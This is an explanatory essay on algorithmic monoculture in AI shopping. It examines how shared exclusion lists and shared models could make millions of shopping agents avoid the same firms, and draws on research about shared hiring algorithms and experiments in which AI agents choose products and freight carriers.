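# Algorithmic monoculture in AI shopping when millions of agents share exclusion lists

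## How shared exclusion lists make separate purchases move together

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, model or data, so their decisions and errors coincide. In online shopping, it could arise through shopping agents, which are AI systems that choose and sometimes pay for products on a user's behalf. A user can give an agent an exclusion list of firms or brands it must not buy from. If many users adopt the same list, their agents stop buying from the same firms at the same time.

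Suppose a million people leave their household orders to agents, and about 450,000 of them have switched on an exclusion list that a campaign group maintains. One evening the group adds an online coffee roaster to the list. The 450,000 users' agents fetch the new version overnight and, from the next morning, skip the roaster whenever they reorder coffee. The users did nothing that day; each had switched on the list weeks or months earlier, possibly because of a different firm on it. The roaster's orders fall, perhaps before it has heard of the list.

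In this example, the roaster is the target firm and the campaign group is the list maker. The users are subscribers, who follow a list that someone else wrote and whose agents adopt its changes automatically. The developer, the company that builds and runs the agent, made no decision about coffee, though its software carried out every refusal. Economists would call the result a demand shock, a sudden change in how much customers buy from a firm.

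### What shopping agents can do in late 2026

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI systems take part in shopping, assistance and delegation. Under assistance, the system draws up a shortlist and the consumer picks from it. Under delegation, the system picks the product and the consumer at most approves the purchase. An exclusion list would work under either arrangement but have more effect under delegation. A user whose shortlist omits an excluded coffee roaster can still look for that roaster, while a user who has delegated the choice gets another roaster's coffee.

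Both kinds are on the market. Amazon offers all its US customers Alexa for Shopping, which compares products, restocks pet food or paper towels on a schedule, and tracks prices. A customer can tell it to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and it will complete the order with the default payment method. For eligible products outside Amazon's own store, customers can use a "Buy For Me" button to have Amazon place the order with another merchant. According to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's programme for outside sellers covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and tens of millions of those products are eligible for Buy For Me.

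Meta's agent, Muse, appeared in September 2026 and can buy from a wider range of businesses. Stripe, the payments company behind its checkout, lets Muse pay instantly at more than a million businesses and issues a single-use virtual card for purchases elsewhere. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reported that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and remembers preferences between sessions. The user approves the total of each purchase in the chat, but this safeguard does little about exclusion, because the approval request covers only the proposed purchase and need not mention the roaster Muse skipped.

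As recently as June 2026, a panel of industry executives agreed that nobody was ready for shopping agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). One panellist said that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. Another thought OpenAI had mishandled its start in commerce when it turned away from Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT. By March, OpenAI had shifted its effort towards helping users find and compare products (Axios, 2026, *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*). By November, Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out agents that buy.

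Many shops block AI shopping agents. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of many smaller merchants, welcomed Muse. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to split in the same way, with firms like Amazon trying to keep human visitors, to whom they can show advertisements and pitch extra purchases. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still found some sites open to agents and others closed.

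These blocks limit how far this scenario applies. A shop that blocks agents has no agent orders to lose. The exposure of a brand that sells mainly through Amazon would depend on whether Amazon's own agent accepted exclusion lists, and Amazon would have little reason to offer a tool that hides its merchants. The most exposed firms seem to be those that sell through open channels and get a good part of their orders from agents.

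There appears to be no documented case of large numbers of agents following one exclusion list. Amazon describes many features for Alexa for Shopping, but none lets a user ban a brand or follow another person's list. It is less clear what Meta, Google and OpenAI offer. An agent that remembers preferences may well obey a user who types "never buy from this roaster", but that instruction would not apply to other users' agents. The full scenario is therefore still hypothetical, and everything that follows about its size and politics is inferred from similar cases.

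In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains how an agent can buy while its user is away. The user signs conditions in advance, such as buying a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and the agent waits until it can meet them. The signed record then serves as evidence in a dispute. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two such conditions, allowed merchants and acceptable items. The *Payment Mandate* adds allowed payees, a range for the amount, a total budget and a few others. None of these conditions is a list of forbidden merchants, so users have no standard way to allow every shop except one.

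A developer could easily work around the gap. Its agent could remove the excluded firms before searching for products, or list the allowed merchants and leave those firms out. Either way, the exclusion would be in the developer's software rather than in the document the user signed. It would also leave little trace, because a merchant the agent never approaches has no mandate to inspect.

The other parts of the mechanism already exist in separate products. Boycat, a browser extension with about 6,000 users on the Chrome store, lets people follow ethical campaigns that its team maintains, and users automatically get the team's changes to its verdicts on brands. It warns human shoppers but doesn't buy anything. Pkg Stats' *Boycott Filter* page describes an add-on for Anthropic's Claude that turns a user's complaint about a brand into an entry on a boycott list, which stays on that user's machine.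 boikot is a community database of company ethics that AI agents can query. Nothing yet seems to link a list that someone maintains for many people to an agent that spends their money. A developer who decided to build that link would need little new technology.

### Three sources of correlation

Two users' agents may both refuse to buy from the roaster by chance or because of a common cause. Correlation measures how closely one agent's exclusion of a firm matches another's, from 0 when the two are independent to 1 when they are identical. At least three things could raise it above 0, and they differ in who chose the firm to exclude and how quickly the agents start excluding it.

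When shopping agents share an exclusion list, the list maker chooses which firms they avoid. Two subscribers to the same list exclude the same names unless one of them overrides an entry, so the correlation between their exclusions is close to 1. A change to the list takes effect at each subscriber's next download, which can be very soon. The browser extension that comes with the Boycott Filter, for example, rereads its list every 30 seconds. Separate lists can also be correlated if they share a source. If a labour group and an environmental group both use the same database of company records, an error in that database reaches the subscribers of both.

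Agents that share a model can avoid the same firms even without a shared list. If users name no firms and write only "avoid companies that treat their workers badly", each agent has to decide which firms to exclude, and agents running on the same model will tend to choose the same ones. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives reasons to expect this. Language models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data and lose some of the variety of human tastes. The leading models also have similar designs and learn from largely overlapping texts, so agents from rival developers may favor the same choices. A million users' agents could therefore avoid the roaster even though no user or list named it.

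The paper sets out a research field and does not test this effect, so its strength remains an open question. Two factors could weaken it: different models can reach different decisions, and an agent that knows its user's income, occupation and past choices may depart from the average. The paper also leaves open what risks arise when large populations of agents update at once. A new version of a model might drop the roaster from a million shortlists on a single day, much as the campaign group's edit did, even if nobody at the developer had thought about the roaster.

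Herding works differently because it needs a sequence, in which people or agents copy what they see others do, even against their own information. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, both published in 1992, showed that this can be rational. An information cascade begins when the choices of earlier people outweigh a later person's private information.

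Suppose shoppers want to avoid the roaster if it cheats its growers, and at first they think the chances are even. Each shopper has one private clue, which is right two times in three. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. The first two shoppers have bad clues and avoid the roaster. The third has a good clue but can infer the two bad ones from the earlier refusals. (This assumes that a second shopper with a good clue, facing evenly balanced evidence, would have followed that clue.) Each bad clue doubles the odds that the roaster cheats, and the good clue halves them, so the odds are two to one that it cheats. The third shopper therefore sensibly ignores their own clue and avoids the roaster too.

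The fourth shopper learns nothing from the third refusal, since the third shopper would have stayed away with either clue. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the roaster is honest, the first two shoppers are both misled one time in nine and both right four times in nine. In the remaining cases their clues conflict, and the process starts again with the next pair. Overall, an honest roaster ends up permanently boycotted one time in five, even though each clue is right two times in three.

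Agents that share an exclusion list agree from the start without any of this copying, regardless of which shops first or whether any can observe the others. The Next Web reported that each Muse user's agent runs in its own isolated virtual machine, so agents cannot reach one another. This isolation makes direct copying between agents difficult, though they may still pick up sales ranks and reviews. It has no effect on a list that every agent downloads or a model that every agent shares.

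Cascades are also easier to reverse than lists. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stressed that a cascade rests on the few clues that started it, so a modest piece of new public information can overturn it. If a credible audit cleared the roaster, the next shoppers might return, but a subscriber's agent would go on refusing until the list maker removed the name or the user dropped the list. Herding could still matter earlier, when people decide which list to follow. A list that people follow because others do would combine the weak evidence of a cascade with the speed and persistence of software.

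### Why a million agents do not average out

If a million users decide independently whether to exclude the roaster, its total sales should stay stable, because some users will exclude it this month while others forgive it, and the differences cancel. When the decisions share a cause, the total can vary much more, as a short formula shows.

Let there be N agents, each of which excludes the roaster with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. Count 1 for an agent that excludes and 0 for one that does not. Each count has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of counts has covariance r·p(1 − p). The excluding share is the sum of all the counts divided by N. Its variance is therefore the N variances plus the N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N², which comes to

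variance = p(1 − p) [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]

As the number of agents grows, the 1/N term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, while the term with r barely changes and approaches r.

Take N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.05, so that on average 50,000 agents exclude the roaster. If the agents are independent (r = 0), the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average, is about 0.02 percentage points. That is about 220 agents, too few for the roaster to notice. If r = 0.2, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is about 9.7 percentage points, or 97,000 agents, which is nearly 450 times as large. The share of agents excluding the roaster then varies about as much as it would with only five independent agents. Having a hundred times as many agents would cut the standard deviation to a tenth if they were independent, but would leave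 it essentially unchanged if r = 0.2.

The share can have a standard deviation of 9.7 points around an average of 5, even though it cannot fall below zero, because the outcomes are lopsided. The opening example shows how. Suppose a fraction s of users subscribe to one common list, which includes the roaster with probability 0.05, and everyone else independently excludes it with the same probability. Two agents' decisions then share a cause only if both users subscribe, which happens with probability s², so the correlation between them is exactly s². A correlation of 0.2 therefore requires about 45% of users to subscribe to the same list.

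| Users on the common list | Correlation r | Standard deviation of the share | Share excluding while the list omits the firm | Share excluding once the list names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.02 points | 5% | no common list |
| 10% | 0.01 | 2.2 points | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 45% | 0.2 | 9.7 points | 2.8% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 21.8 points | 0% | 100% |

In the 45% case, the roaster has long periods in which fewer than 3% of agents avoid it, fewer than if there were no list. Then one edit raises the figure to 47.5%. Even in the 10% case, where the correlation might look negligible in a survey, the spread is a hundred times what it would be if agents chose independently, because a large number of agents does not average out a cause they all share.

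Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the mistakes of AI buyers would leave market prices undistorted only if each consumer were too small to move prices and the mistakes were independent of one another and averaged out to zero. In their examples, these conditions fail when agents have a systematic bias towards certain marketplaces or when a third party manipulates agents' choices. A shared exclusion list also breaks the independence condition, although the list need not be a mistake and a list maker whom users have chosen to follow is not obviously manipulating anyone.

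The figures above are illustrations, and there seems to be no measured value of r for real shopping agents. The formula also treats all agents as alike, although real households spend very different amounts. The share of agents that exclude the roaster is not the share of revenue it loses, because many subscribers may never have bought its coffee and many of its customers may not use agents.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how many orders pass through agents, how many users follow one list, and how many of those users were customers of the target firm. The formula cannot settle attribution, which is the question of whose act it is and whether it is a political act for which the developer must answer. A correlation of 0.2 gives the same spread whether it comes from a campaign group's list, a model's reading of a vague wish, or shoppers who copied one another, but different people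 made the decisive choice in each case. Current disputes about liability offer limited guidance, since they mostly concern purchases that went wrong. Courtney Robinson of the open finance company Akoya, whom Kahn quotes, called liability "wide open right now" when an agent buys something its user did not intend. The roaster, by contrast, would be complaining about orders that never came, from users whose agents followed their instructions.

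## Shared hiring algorithms and the argument over monoculture

No one seems to have measured how often shopping agents refuse the same firms, but researchers have studied a similar problem in hiring, where many employers buy their screening software from a few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue, by May 2023. The job applicant corresponds to the coffee roaster, and the employers correspond to the users' agents. One important difference is that an employer who hires someone takes that person off the market, while a household that buys coffee usually leaves plenty for everyone else.

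### Why a better shared ranking can produce worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether two employers do better by sharing one accurate algorithm or by each using its own, less accurate judgement. In their model, each employer wants to hire one person from the same pool, and neither knows the candidates' true value. An employer can rank them with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other employer's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

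Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, a more accurate algorithm can leave both employers worse off. However accurate the private evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each employer would rationally adopt whatever the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who comes first, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its runner-up. The second is that the employer who hires second does better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

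A small example shows how this happens. Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the two the paper analyses, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The factor is 2 for the private evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time on a private ranking and 60% of the time on the algorithm's. The average value of an employer's hire is as follows.

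| This employer uses | Other employer uses its own evaluator | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both employers adopt it and get 123.9 each, slightly less than the 124.1 each would have had if neither had used it. The shared ranking mistakenly puts the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither employer hires that person. With two private rankings, the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time, even though each ranking is less accurate, because the second employer makes a separate judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee with two jobs to fill. Under their conditions, it should hire its first choice, then make a new ranking the next day to fill the second job, instead of taking the runner-up from the old one.

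The loss is usually small. In one of the paper's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three employers, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other models of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm or even helps. The result also applies poorly to shopping, because it depends on the second employer having to choose from whoever is left, while a household that orders second can buy the same coffee as the first.

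### Measuring who fails everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the harm to applicants rather than employers. It introduces the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. The measure is the share of people who fail everywhere divided by the share who would do so if the decisions were independent. For example, if two lenders each refuse 10% of applicants and decide independently, both will refuse the same 1%. If both refuse the same 4% instead, the ratio is 4.

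The division matters because inaccurate systems are more likely to all fail the same person, even when their errors are unrelated. For two decision-makers who each refuse a share p, the ratio equals 1 + r(1 − p)/p, where r is the correlation in the earlier variance formula. In the roaster example, p = 0.05 and r = 0.2, so two agents picked at random would both exclude the roaster 4.8 times as often as independent agents would.

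The 2022 paper also tested whether shared components raise the ratio. In one experiment, the researchers used US census data to train separate models to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. They trained some sets of models on the same sample of people and others on separate samples. Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio but barely changed error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In some runs, though, sharing had no effect on the ratio or lowered it.

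Sharing a large pretrained model gave more mixed results. In tests on photographs of faces, models built on CLIP failed the same people less consistently than models trained from scratch. How the researchers adapted CLIP also affected this consistency. These were simple classification tasks, very different from shopping, but the results are a reason to doubt that agents running on the same model must refuse the same firms.

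The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues used hiring records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software marks applicants who score below 0.5 as "do not recommend", which usually ends the application.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected every time. If each position had independently rejected the overall average of 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten, but there were only 522 people in this group, so that is about twenty people. The authors also compared the results with chance using each position's actual rejection rate, and found more blanket rejections than expected, whatever the number of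 applications. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all rely on a single vendor.

Few of these applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most of the overlap seems to have come from the data, since applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days and different models used the same stored results. This is similar to the earlier shopping case of two campaign groups whose lists share a database.

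The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. An applicant who tried enough employers would therefore get through eventually. But within a realistic range of jobs, applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study did not measure ability separately, so it cannot show how many of the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well.

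### The exclusion objection and the reply

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both homogenization papers, and the law professor Deborah Hellman had already objected to this pattern on moral grounds. They argue that one employer does not wrong an applicant merely by using an arbitrary criterion, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own hiring aims well. The moral problem arises when a whole sector uses the same algorithm, because its mistakes about an applicant are repeated at each employer and can shut that person out of work altogether. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, note that Creel and Hellman consider this unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall.

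Creel has since put the objection in contractualist terms, which ask whether the people affected could reasonably reject an arrangement. On her view, people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion instead of moving it to other people. This version comes from a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss at length in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They reject the objection, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on the downsides of sharing algorithms.

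Their main reply is that rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all, even when every employer uses the same ranking. Once the first employer hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's top candidate. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. The 2022 homogenization paper had already acknowledged that some people must miss out everywhere when candidates outnumber jobs.

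Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and two employers who each hire one person. If both employers use the same algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C is not hired only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six, A-B-C and B-A-C.

With two algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job if the first employer ranks A first (two rankings) and the second ranks B above C (three rankings), which accounts for six pairs. C also gets no job if the first employer ranks B first and the second ranks A above C, which accounts for another six. If all rankings are equally likely, C's chance of being jobless is therefore 12/36, or one third, the same as with one shared algorithm.

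C is no safer with two algorithms, because C can miss out without being last on either list. This happens if the first employer's ranking is A-C-B and the second's is B-C-A. But the equal odds depend on knowing nothing about the algorithms. If every available algorithm put one group or another at the bottom, sharing one would certainly exclude a whole group, while using several might not. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but they also describe cases in which using several algorithms is riskier.

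A shared hiring algorithm can change which candidates are left out, even when the number left out stays the same. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many employers and a fixed number of jobs. When employers judged candidates independently and extreme errors were rare enough, almost all the jobs went to the strongest candidates, because a strong candidate needed only one employer to score them above the bar. Under a shared algorithm, some of those candidates got no job. But everyone who was hired got their first-choice employer, because a candidate who received one offer received offers from every employer.

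Hedden and Raghavan concede that the count changes if every employer accepts anyone who scores above the same fixed threshold. Suppose C has a 50% chance of clearing the threshold on any one algorithm. Two employers who share an algorithm both reject C half the time, while two with independent algorithms both reject C a quarter of the time. C averages one rejection in either case, but employers who share an algorithm always make the same decision. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this example assumes more people get jobs when there are more algorithms, which they see no reason to expect.

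The pymetrics data fit this threshold case, at least at the screening stage. They record who got past the software, not who was hired, so they can show more blanket rejections than chance would produce without contradicting the argument about jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think getting past a screen is often worth little to someone who does not get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In one simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few bad early results can lead people to abandon the better option permanently. If they are split into groups with separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option.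 They add that a shared system could avoid much of the problem by pooling many independent judgements or by deliberately trying uncertain options, as some large platforms do.

### An exclusion list as a fixed threshold

These papers do not discuss exclusion lists, so applying them to shopping is an inference. A list seems to work like a threshold, because the agent removes listed firms before it compares prices or quality. A listed roaster therefore does not become the next choice when other roasters sell out.

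Suppose 1,000 households each have an agent order coffee from one of three roasters, and the two most popular can fill 400 orders each. If every agent ranks the third roaster last, it still gets the remaining 200 orders. If every agent excludes it, it gets none, and 200 households have to go without coffee or override their lists.

Most roasters can probably fill more orders than this, so even a shared ranking could leave the third roaster with no orders. It could still move up the ranking by cutting its price or improving its coffee, but neither would help with an agent that had already excluded it.

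The case in Hedden and Raghavan closest to AI shopping is film awards. Every jury can give its prize to the same actor, so they accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would. They expect competition to limit the effect, because few people would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Coffee buyers have no similar reason to differ, since a household loses nothing when its neighbours buy from the same roaster.

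The argument from fixed numbers still holds in a weaker form. If households drink as much coffee as before, each order the target firm loses goes to a rival, and total spending on coffee may hardly change. But this protects the coffee trade as a whole, not any particular roaster. In hiring, a fixed number of jobs also fixes the number of people who get one, because each person takes only one job, whereas one roaster could fill all the coffee orders.

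Jain and colleagues, following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, call a decision that controls access to opportunities a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference. An exclusion list is an absolute bar for subscribers' agents. Its reach depends on how many users subscribe. In the earlier example, 45% of users were on one list, and the other 55% could still buy from the roaster. If agents counted a listing against a firm instead of refusing to buy from it, the list would work more like a ranking.

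The argument about lost information applies only in part. When people avoid a roaster because its coffee is stale, a few households that keep buying can discover that it has improved. But they can't learn from the coffee whether a roaster has stopped cheating its growers, so subscribers depend on the list maker to check again. A list maker that never does could keep a reformed firm excluded for years.

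### Whether a firm has a job seeker's claim

Creel and Hellman's objection concerns people shut out of something as important as work, and it may not extend to a coffee roaster. The hiring papers do not address whether it does, so both answers below are inferences from their arguments.

The objection to shared hiring algorithms may not apply to a roaster that shopping agents exclude, partly because long unemployment damages a person's income, health and freedom to shape their life, and a company has no life of its own to damage. The argument that nobody owes the roaster an order is weaker, because no single employer owes a particular applicant a job either, and the objection is to what happens when all employers refuse the same person.

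Creel's test gives a better reason to say no, because it requires an alternative with little downside. Employers could choose at random among several equally good algorithms and lose little or nothing. But a shopping agent that ignored the list at random would sometimes buy from a firm its user had decided to avoid, so the roaster would regain orders only from subscribers who didn't want to buy from it.

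One argument for the roaster is that a family running a small roastery may depend on its sales as much as an employee depends on a wage, and its staff and growers would also lose income if agents excluded it. Jain and colleagues also argue that a severe bottleneck can often violate equal opportunity even when its criteria are legitimate. If most coffee orders went through agents that followed one list, the list maker would have considerable control over who could make a living selling coffee, which would be troubling even if every entry were accurate.

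The roaster's case is stronger still if the entry is wrong. Subscribers would lose nothing they wanted from a correction, since they meant to avoid firms that cheat growers and this one does not. The list maker could notify firms before listing them, publish its evidence and review old entries, all at modest cost. These measures would pass Creel's test, while forcing people to buy would not.

The roaster probably has no claim to the business of people who object to what it actually does. But it does seem to have a claim to an accurate entry and a way to challenge it. This claim grows stronger as more of its potential customers follow the list, and it would be weaker for a large chain with many other ways to sell. The list maker would be the first to owe the roaster an answer, because it added the roaster to the list and can remove it.

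## Two experiments with AI agents that buy

Two groups of researchers have run experiments that are closer to household shopping than screening job applicants is, by letting AI agents choose products or suppliers. Both measured how strongly the agents' choices concentrated on a favourite. Neither group gave an agent an exclusion list, so any conclusion about a firm that agents avoid is an inference.

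### A mock store with eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The shop sold eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, and displayed eight real Amazon listings for each kind in two rows of four. The agent looked at a screenshot and put one product in the basket. The researchers told it only to choose something that would suit a typical person. The shop had no detail pages, so the agent had to decide from the listings alone.

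To estimate market shares, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in each category and shuffled the products' positions each time. The October 2025 version of the paper compares Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude bought the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness watch, 45% of the time, while the other two bought it about 25% of the time. With eight watches on the page, an even split would give each 12.5%. Some brands sold nothing, including Amazon Basics and Arrow in the stapler category.

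In another experiment, the researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to estimate the effect of each separately. The shop's "Overall Pick" label raised the chance of selection for a product that started at 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. By the same estimates, a 10% price cut would raise a 10% chance of selection only to about 12%.

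Labels and page order are therefore also common causes like those discussed earlier. A shop that moves its endorsement from one roaster to another could shift the orders of every agent that reads the page, even without a shared exclusion list.

The researchers also observed a sudden change in demand by accident. During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they reran the market-share trials with the same products and prices. The Fitbit Versa lost about 25 percentage points of the watch market, and Kenmore lost nearly 26 points among washing machines. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed. The model had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page before the update, and afterwards it favoured the top.

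This supports the earlier concern that a new model could drop a roaster from many shortlists in one day, but the evidence comes from only one update in a test shop, where every agent had the same vague instructions. Without an update, the choices of Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed between early August and late September 2025, while Gemini's preference for the top row grew.

### Following an instruction to buy or to avoid

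An exclusion list works only if the agent obeys it. Allouah and colleagues tested whether agents obeyed three kinds of instruction: stay within a budget, choose the pink product, or choose a named brand. Each page contained exactly one correct product, and the researchers ran each task 50 times in each of two categories.

All seven models followed the brand instruction in every trial. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 exceeded the budget, in 4% of trials. The three Claude models sometimes chose the wrong colour, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 3.8% of trials. The GPT and Gemini models made no mistakes on these tasks.

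None of the tasks told an agent never to buy from a particular firm. An agent could probably follow that instruction easily when the listing names the firm, since it must recognise the same kind of label as in the brand test. It could be harder when a firm sells under several names. An agent told to avoid the roaster might still buy coffee that the roaster packs for a supermarket's own label.

Telling agents to ignore something also worked less well than telling them to look for something. When the researchers told agents to ignore a product's position, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, and Gemini's preference for the top row weakened but did not disappear. When the researchers added an instruction to put price first, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 81% to 165%, compared with about 20% under the ordinary instructions. Instructions to exclude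 a brand may work better than instructions to ignore position, however, because position influences agents subtly, while they can check a brand name.

A developer doesn't have to rely on the model to follow exclusion instructions. *MACS* (2026) describes a conversational shopping system that turns brand exclusions into conditions in its database query, so the search does not return excluded products. A second filter checks product titles, because the brand field in some catalogue entries contained words such as "New" instead of a manufacturer's name. If a search finds fewer than three products, the system drops less important requirements and tells the user which ones. It never drops a brand exclusion or a price ceiling.

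### Newer models and live chatbots

In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues presented the mock-store experiment with newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview). They again reported that choices differed between models and could concentrate on a few sellers. Newer models have since replaced these too, so the exact market shares matter less than the recurring pattern.

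The evidence on position is more mixed. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that a hotel's place in a list of five barely affected most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first place by about 26 percentage points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), the agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the other cues were weak. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced the chance of a listing being inspected less for agents than for people.

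Live chatbots also give more varied answers than the mock store might suggest. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

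Part of the difference may come from the options available. The mock store showed every agent the same eight products, whereas a chatbot that searches the web may find a different selection each time. Two users who ask the same live chatbot for coffee may therefore get different roasters. If both subscribe to the same exclusion list, their results will still vary only among roasters that are not on the list.

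### A freight market with fifty buying agents

The mock store recorded one choice at a time, so no purchase affected the next. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market that reacts to the agents' choices. In each thirty-day simulation, fifty AI agents acting for shippers (companies with goods to send) chose among twenty carriers (trucking firms). The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini by default, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as alternatives.

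Each day, every agent had one load of 5 to 30 tons to send. It read a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, daily capacity and scores for specialist expertise. It also had a summary of its last five shipments and a fixed priority, such as low cost or reliability. The agent then ranked three carriers, and the platform offered them the load in that order until one had room. If all three were full, the load did not ship that day and the shipper incurred a delay cost.

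Completed shipments produced reviews, which changed the ratings on later days. Carriers also adjusted their prices after each day according to this rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (tons requested ÷ daily capacity − 1)]

The tons requested include the loads a carrier took and those it turned away. Suppose a carrier can move 50 tons a day and shippers ask it to move 150. Requests are three times its capacity, so its price rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1), or 20%. If shippers ask for exactly 50 tons, the price stays the same, and if they ask for nothing, it falls by 10%. The price cannot drop below 105% of the carrier's cost or rise above a fixed ceiling.

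On the first day, before they had any history to learn from, many agents chose the same carrier. In one set of carriers that the researchers tested repeatedly, the favourite received 34 to 38 of the GPT agents' 50 first choices. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also chose that carrier most often. It was cheap and had a high reliability score. When the researchers drew new sets of carriers, the favourite changed and received between 14 and 37 first choices.

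No carrier could have met that demand. The average load weighed 16 tons, so 38 loads would come to about 600 tons. The largest carriers could move only about 70 tons a day, so most of the requests had to go elsewhere.

Over the following days, demand spread out. The researchers tracked the three largest carriers' share of first choices, using a running record weighted toward recent days. In the default runs, this share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% at the end of the month, compared with 18% if choices had been random. In one run, the original favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price hit the ceiling within 13 days.

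Capacity limits, rather than the price rule, were the main cause of this. The researchers repeated the simulation with prices that reacted half as fast, and then a fifth as fast. The favourite lost support more slowly, but by day 30 it had about 15% to 17% of first choices at every speed. Full carriers kept turning away loads, which then went to other carriers, and prices determined how quickly the agents switched away from the favourite.

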